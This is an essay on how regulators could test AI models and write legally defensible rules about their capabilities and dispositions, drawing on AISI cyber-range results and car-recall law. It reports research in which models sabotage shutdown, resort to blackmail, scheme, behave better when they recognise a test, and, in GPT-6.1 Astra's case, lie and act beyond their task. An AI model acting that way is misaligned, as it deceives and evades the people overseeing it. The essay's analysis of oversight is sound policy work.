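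*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for "a lot longer".

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence, ruling out with 95% confidence a true success rate below about 78% under the same conditions. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so another laboratory with a copy of the network could repeat all twelve for only about $2,000.

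Still, a smaller budget could have changed the result. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes into failures, and a $100 limit would have done the same to at least half of each model's successes. A rule would also have to specify how to count unfinished runs. AISI left them out of GPT-6 Astra's total, which is sensible if the equipment broke down but too generous if the model got stuck.

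In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) sets out the long list of caveats that AISI published. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. An error in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started from a better position than AISI had intended.

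### What a protocol can cure

The router error is the easiest of these to deal with. A protocol could require a second team to check the network before each test, and a regulator that found a mistake afterwards could correct it and run the test again. If the regulator kept the original result, it would have to show that the mistake made no difference. Its one good argument would be that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show the error alone was not enough to break in, provided that model had the same head start. That would support a claim that the newer models were much more capable than the old one, but not that they could have broken into the network as AISI designed it.

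A protocol can also specify the time limit, the number of runs, the date of the software updates, the treatment of unfinished runs and the version of the model. The version matters because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The missing Windows protection is harder to deal with, because requiring it won't help if the simulation can't run it. The regulator would need different equipment.

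Whether the disabled safeguards count as a flaw depends on the law. The broad definition in Executive Order 14110 covered dangerous models even if their developers had added safeguards. AISI's tests suit a rule like that, or one concerned with thieves who steal a model and strip out its protections. But they are the wrong tests for a rule about what the public can do with the released product, and AISI itself said that the results don't reflect public use.

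The remaining problems are about how well the test represents real attacks, and more precise drafting wouldn't remove them. Zero Energy is a small network with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that accumulates in real companies. The attack was probably easier because nobody was defending the network, but it may have been harder because there were no careless employees or forgotten machines to exploit. AISI also noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Some of these errors overstate the danger and others understate it, so a regulator couldn't correct for them by subtracting a few points.

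Adding human defenders would make the test more realistic but less repeatable, since one team might spot an intruder that another missed. Testing vacuum cleaners with dust involves the same trade-off. Automated defenders that follow fixed rules would be a reasonable compromise if someone had compared them with human defenders.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. A court would probably accept safety as a reason for a less realistic test, but the regulator would need to give that reason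 in its record and explain why the result was still informative.

Someone also has to connect the result to the legal standard. AISI said its findings support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both models for cyber capability. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI had other evidence, but no formula determines whether 12 successes on Zero Energy, a single simulated system, show that a model could do the same to "many" real ones. If a statute copied OpenAI's definition, opposing experts could agree on every number in AISI's report and still disagree about whether the model met the definition.

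## Why are judgments about a model's dispositions harder to defend, and can that be cured?

Judgments about what a model tends to do are harder to defend because the result may change if the testers alter the situation or the model detects that it is being tested. A rule can reduce these problems by naming a specific behaviour and a way to count it. American law on car defects even lets the government act against a dangerous tendency without publishing a test beforehand, but the government must still prove that the product is at fault.

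### What makes a tendency hard to measure

The obvious measure for a cyberattack test is the number of tasks solved, but testers can measure deception as lies per run, per statement or per opportunity to lie. A model that works alone for ten hours may look bad per run and good per statement. A simple count also gives a minor lie about formatting the same weight as a lie about a disabled monitor.

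Tests of a model's dispositions also have no agreed pass mark. A regulator can defend a cyberattack threshold by describing what an attacker could do with a model that reaches it. The regulator would have more trouble explaining why the public should accept a model that misleads its user in 2% of runs but not one that does so in 3%.

Small changes to a scenario can greatly change the test result. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of arithmetic problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also told o3 to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in only 7 of 100.

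In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman, Elstner, Avramidou and colleagues (2026) looked for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the user doesn't share. They found very little in realistic settings but could produce a lot by adding text that encouraged the model to pursue goals. Even then, removing a single software tool in one case cut the rate from 59% to 3%. A developer's expert witness would look for a similarly small change that undercut any damaging test result.

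Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

This matters if a model behaves better when it treats a situation as a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 run a fictional company's email, where messages revealed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it had written that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of runs where it had written that the situation was a test. This is only a correlation, but Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) found evidence of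 a causal effect. Covert rule-breaking became more common when they removed remarks about being tested from models' written reasoning.

A model can hold back in a capability test too, but if it succeeds, that is still evidence that it has the capability. Good behaviour in a disposition test is weaker evidence, because a model that behaves badly elsewhere might behave well if it recognised the test.

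Experts may also disagree about what a transcript means. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, examined Palisade's shutdown experiment and concluded that the models were probably confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Rerunning the original test would not show whether "self-preservation" or "misunderstanding" was the better description. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming with 1970s studies of whether apes could learn language. They thought both fields relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human motives in ambiguous behaviour.

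Even an undisputed result describes only the situations the testers tried. If a model tells no lies in 1,000 independent runs, the testers can be 95% confident that it lies in less than about 0.3% of runs under those conditions. Over a million runs a day under the same conditions, it could still lie up to about 3,000 times. Conditions in real use would be different, and the test alone can't show whether the model would lie more or less often.

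American courts would probably tolerate much of this if an agency had measured the variation and explained its choices, as the EPA did for its toxicity tests. The agency would find it hardest to justify inferring a model's behavior in deployment from its behavior in tests.

### Why the government lost the X-car case

In 1983 the US government sued General Motors to make it recall all its 1980 X-cars, alleging that they tended to skid. The road-safety agency, NHTSA, believed the rear wheels were prone to "premature" lock-up, meaning they stopped turning too early when the driver braked, which could make the car spin. The government lost at trial and again on appeal.

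In *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, Starr (1988) explained for the D.C. Circuit that the word "premature" caused much of the trouble. Any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery road, and many American cars of the period were designed to lock their rear wheels before the front ones because this shortens the stopping distance. The X-car was therefore defective only if its wheels locked sooner than a driver would reasonably expect, which the trial judge had called "a subjective judgment of the driver".

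Twelve drivers testified that their cars had swung round under moderate braking, and the government also had sworn statements from 41 more and well over a thousand written complaints. The courts accepted that these people had skidded. But the drivers couldn't know how much the road surface, worn tyres or their own steering had contributed, and 82.5% of the reported skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

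General Motors relied on measurements from tests that it and NHTSA had run on 302 X-cars, including 71 that owners had complained about, and on 528 comparable cars. The X-cars were no more likely than the comparable cars to lock their rear wheels first. No test reproduced the skids that the drivers had described.

The government also argued that X-cars had attracted an unusual number of complaints, but NHTSA had itself influenced that evidence. In January 1983 it gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and about 53 million people saw it. The agency didn't tell the networks that it had chosen a slippery surface and forbidden the driver to ease off the brakes or correct the steering. General Motors and NHTSA received more reports of skidding in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast they had received only 124 reports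 about the 611,651 cars that earlier recalls had left unchanged, a rate comparable to that of cars NHTSA had investigated and cleared.

Starr kept the ruling narrow. Complaints alone might prove a defect in another case. The government must show that the vehicle was responsible, rather than the driver or the road, but it doesn't have to identify the engineering fault.

A regulator relying on alarming AI transcripts could lose in the same way. The developer would blame ambiguous instructions, faulty tools or the users, and would ask how rival models behaved on the same tasks. If the testers had left the model no acceptable option, the developer could compare their scenario to the film.

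But the case also suggests that regulators can address a tendency by writing the rule around something testers can measure. Testers could measure the order in which a car's wheels locked, though not whether they locked prematurely. In 1985, shortly before the trial ended, NHTSA proposed a new brake standard that would in practice require the front wheels to lock first. It adopted the standard in 1995, so it took ten years to move from judging brakes by what a driver expects to judging them by the order in which the wheels lock.

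### Could an agency have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting what it had done.

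OpenAI did not have to prove any of this, because a company can delay its own product on a hunch. An agency that ordered the same delay would have to justify it in court if the developer sued.

The comparison with an earlier model would help the agency. An unrealistic scenario is unrealistic for both models, so some of its faults cancel out. General Motors won largely because its cars were no worse than competitors' cars, whereas Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the model before it. The comparison would be less useful if only one model recognised the tests as tests.

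The agency would also need enough runs. Suppose the older model exceeded its authority in 20 of 1,000 runs and the newer one in 30. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. With 10,000 runs each and the same percentages, a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance.

Even a clear difference would not show that the new model was too dangerous to sell. The developer would point out that the older model was still on the market at 2%, and perhaps that a rival's model scored 5%. A rule that prohibited any decline would also set a stricter standard for developers whose previous models had behaved better. The agency would do better to compare every new model with the same fixed limit.

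More capable models also complicate the count. Gangwar reports that OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. A model that takes on longer tasks has more chances to overstep in each run, even if it is no more likely to do so at any given step. An agency could measure both the rate per run and the rate per step, but it would have to say which one mattered.

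If the agency had published the two tests and a limit in advance, it would have had a fair chance of defending a short delay while the developer tried to fix the problem. An open-ended order that simply called the model deceptive would have been much harder to defend. It would have looked more like the designation of Anthropic that a California court struck down after "trust" had become the government's only specific concern.

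### The power to recall a defect

The X-car case was about weak evidence, not the lack of a published standard. NHTSA's safety standards must be objective, as the crash-dummy case showed, but the same Act lets the agency seek a recall for a safety "defect" that violates no standard. The Act defines "defect" circularly, as including any defect in performance, construction, components or materials.

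The D.C. Circuit gave "defect" a workable meaning in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*. The wheels of some pickup trucks were breaking, and the company blamed misuse by their owners. As Starr summarises the decision, a vehicle is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, and any more than a trivial number is significant. The government can prove this from the vehicle's performance record alone. The court presumes that the failures happened in ordinary use unless the manufacturer proves gross and unforeseeable abuse or neglect.

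The defect must also create an unreasonable risk. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the trial opinion in the X-car case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated this as a matter of common sense and said that any defect involving a loss of control presumptively creates such a risk.

Car makers have also recalled vehicles because of how their software behaved. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its driver-assistance software let them roll slowly through stop signs. The cars were able to stop, so the problem was a disposition. Waymo recalled thousands of driverless cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*.

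No federal standard specified how either company's software should drive, but traffic laws already required drivers to stop at stop signs. There is no equivalent set of rules for an AI agent that deletes a customer's files, although contract law and computer-crime law cover some such cases. A defect law for AI would therefore need an outside standard of correct behaviour, and the user's instructions are the most obvious candidate.

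Statutes that prohibit an "unreasonable risk" have survived for decades, and agencies that lose under them often lose because of their evidence. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), a federal appeals court struck down a ban on a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The commission had measured the gas mostly in houses whose occupants had complained, and estimated the cancer risk from a single experiment on 240 rats. The court thought the houses unrepresentative and the experiment too small for a precise estimate. Under *Johnson*, however, a risk standard may be void for vagueness if judges have to apply it to an imagined case.

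Courts let governments confine people because of how they are likely to behave. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the confinement of a man with a long record of sexual offences against children. The state had to prove past conduct and a mental condition that made him likely to offend again. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court had required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state commits someone to a mental hospital, partly because psychiatric judgments are uncertain. If governments can act on such predictions about people, there is no general legal bar to acting on predictions about software. The cases also suggest that an AI rule should start from recorded conduct and require stronger proof when the consequences are more severe.

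### Objective standards for automated driving

NHTSA has struggled to turn good driving into an objective standard. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) warned that a standard for automated driving might be premature. The agency would first have to decide what to measure and then set a minimum level. If it measured the wrong thing, it could give the public false confidence and hold back better technology.

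The 2020 notice discussed an obstacle course with dummy cars, pedestrians and cyclists. NHTSA thought such a course would probably be inadequate on its own as a legal test of competence, though it might help inform buyers. In the meantime, the agency would rely on guidance and its authority over defects.

Almost six years later, NHTSA is still at an early stage. Its 2026 agenda includes a plan to ask the public how to assess automated vehicles. The agency expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards.

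The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg News that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The law firm Sidley is doubtful because even a proposed rule is far off.

NHTSA has moved faster on equipment. In June 2026 it proposed to let driverless vehicles omit the brake pedal if they still met the existing stopping distances (Crowell, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In October it proposed further equipment rules, including cyan lights for automated vehicles (Carter, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, 2026). An inspector can measure a stopping distance or the colour of a lamp, but it is much harder to write a test for whether a car behaves sensibly around an ambulance,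 one of the problems Morrison has asked companies to fix.

In January 2025 NHTSA also proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would accept independent assessments and public reporting in return for possible exemptions from older standards. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. Crowell quotes a car-industry group's warning that for most applicants the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits. A voluntary assessment of AI models' dispositions could fail for the same reason unless developers got something valuable in return.

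International rules take a different approach. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its system is free from unreasonable risk. The drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a report of a March meeting published by GlobalAutoRegs.

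Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft with requirements as broad as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, which must be objective. Congress could let an AI agency use safety cases by leaving the word "objective" out of the statute. The agency would then have to judge each argument on its merits, and companies would be less able to predict the outcome.

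### Four ways to write the rule

The simplest remedy is to define a behaviour instead of a trait. A rule against "deceptive" models could instead prohibit a model from reporting that it has completed a step when the computer's logs show that it has not. Nobody would have to decide what the model intended. A written protocol would fix the testing conditions, as it does for a capability test, and would also specify how graders should treat doubtful cases. This would meet most objections about vagueness and repeatability, but the rule would miss other kinds of deception, such as a true statement that leaves out the important fact.

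A fixed protocol also gives developers a reason to train for the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. American law already prohibited such "defeat devices", and researchers helped expose the fraud by testing cars on ordinary roads. An AI regulator could likewise compare test results with privacy-protected records of real use. Banning deliberate cheating would not be enough, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

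A law can instead require developers to assess dispositions and publish the results, as SB 53 does for catastrophic risks. A court would then ask whether the developer carried out the assessment and reported it honestly, which is easier to prove than whether the model is deceptive. The agency would not have to defend a pass mark. But a developer could publish a bad result and release the model anyway, and developers could challenge compulsory publication on free-speech grounds. If each developer chose its own tests, the results would also be hard to compare, so the law could require all developers to run at least one common test.

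A rebuttable presumption would give the government more power. Following *Wheels*, a statute could presume that a model has a dangerous tendency if it deletes customers' data without permission more than five times per million tasks. The developer could rebut this by showing that users had deliberately provoked the model or that another company's software was at fault. The burden would therefore fall on the developer, which has the best access to the logs. The Supreme Court has long required a rational connection between the proven fact and the presumed one, so the government would need evidence that unauthorised deletions indicate a wider problem.

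The government can also wait for incidents and act on those. When an incident happens in ordinary use, the regulator doesn't have to extrapolate from laboratory tests, and the developer can't say that the scenario was artificial. The two sides may still dispute the cause, as the X-car case shows, so developers would have to keep detailed logs. The weakness is that someone may already have been hurt, so this approach suits common harms that people can repair. For rare and irreversible harms, a regulator would have to act on tests and near misses, and its strongest evidence would usually be about what the model can do.

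These remedies work better together. For example, three verified incidents could trigger a standard test, and a bad result could justify a short pause. The agency would then have evidence from both real use and a controlled setting, and each would offset some of the other's weaknesses.

### A cap of 1%

Suppose an agency adopts a rule that a model may take unauthorised actions in no more than 1% of runs. Testers find unauthorised actions in 14 of 1,000 runs, or 1.4%, so the model seems to have failed.

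But 1,000 runs are only a sample of what the model might do under the same conditions. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 2.3%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Since this one includes 1%, the result is compatible with a model that meets the 1% cap and with one that far exceeds it.

The rule must therefore specify who bears the uncertainty. If the agency has to prove a violation, so that the whole interval must lie above 1%, the model passes. If the developer has to prove compliance, so that the whole interval must lie below 1%, the model fails. It also fails if only the observed rate counts. The table shows the outcomes for other results under each version of the rule.

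| Runs with an unauthorised action, out of 1,000 | Agency must prove a violation | Observed rate decides | Developer must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 to 10 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 11 to 16 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 18 or more | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The table leaves out 17 because one standard formula for the interval puts the lower end just above 1% and another puts it just below. A rule that doesn't name the formula could lead to a lawsuit over a single run.

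Using the observed rate produces errors in both directions, even though it looks neutral. A model with a true rate of 0.9% would fail about 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.4% would pass about 17% of the time. More runs would reduce these errors. If testers found 140 unauthorised actions in 10,000 runs, the interval would be roughly 1.2% to 1.6%, and the model would fail under all three versions.

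Who bears the burden of proof should depend on the consequence. An agency that wants to fine a developer would normally have to prove the violation. If a statute required a licence before release, it could make the applicant prove compliance, as drug companies must prove that their products work. Either arrangement could be lawful. If the rule didn't specify who bears the burden, the developer of the model with 14 unauthorised actions would have a good fair-notice argument, because it could reasonably have read the rule as allowing that result.

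A precise interval also depends on the runs being independent. Suppose the testers ran 20 scenarios 50 times each, and all 14 unauthorised actions occurred in one scenario. The model overstepped in 28% of those runs and in none of the other 950. Leaving that scenario out would have reduced the score to zero, and running it twice as often would have raised it to about 2.7%. The agency would have to explain why its mix of scenarios resembled real use, and it could not do that by adding more runs.

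Graders can change the result too. If a second grader decided that five of the 14 actions were within a fair reading of the instructions, the observed rate would fall to 0.9%. The rule could require two graders and a way to settle disagreements, but it would still need to define "unauthorised" and specify whether opening the wrong folder counts the same as deleting a backup.

The model may also have recognised some runs as tests. If it recognised half of them and behaved perfectly in those, its failure rate in the other half was 2.8%, twice the official score. The agency could look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.
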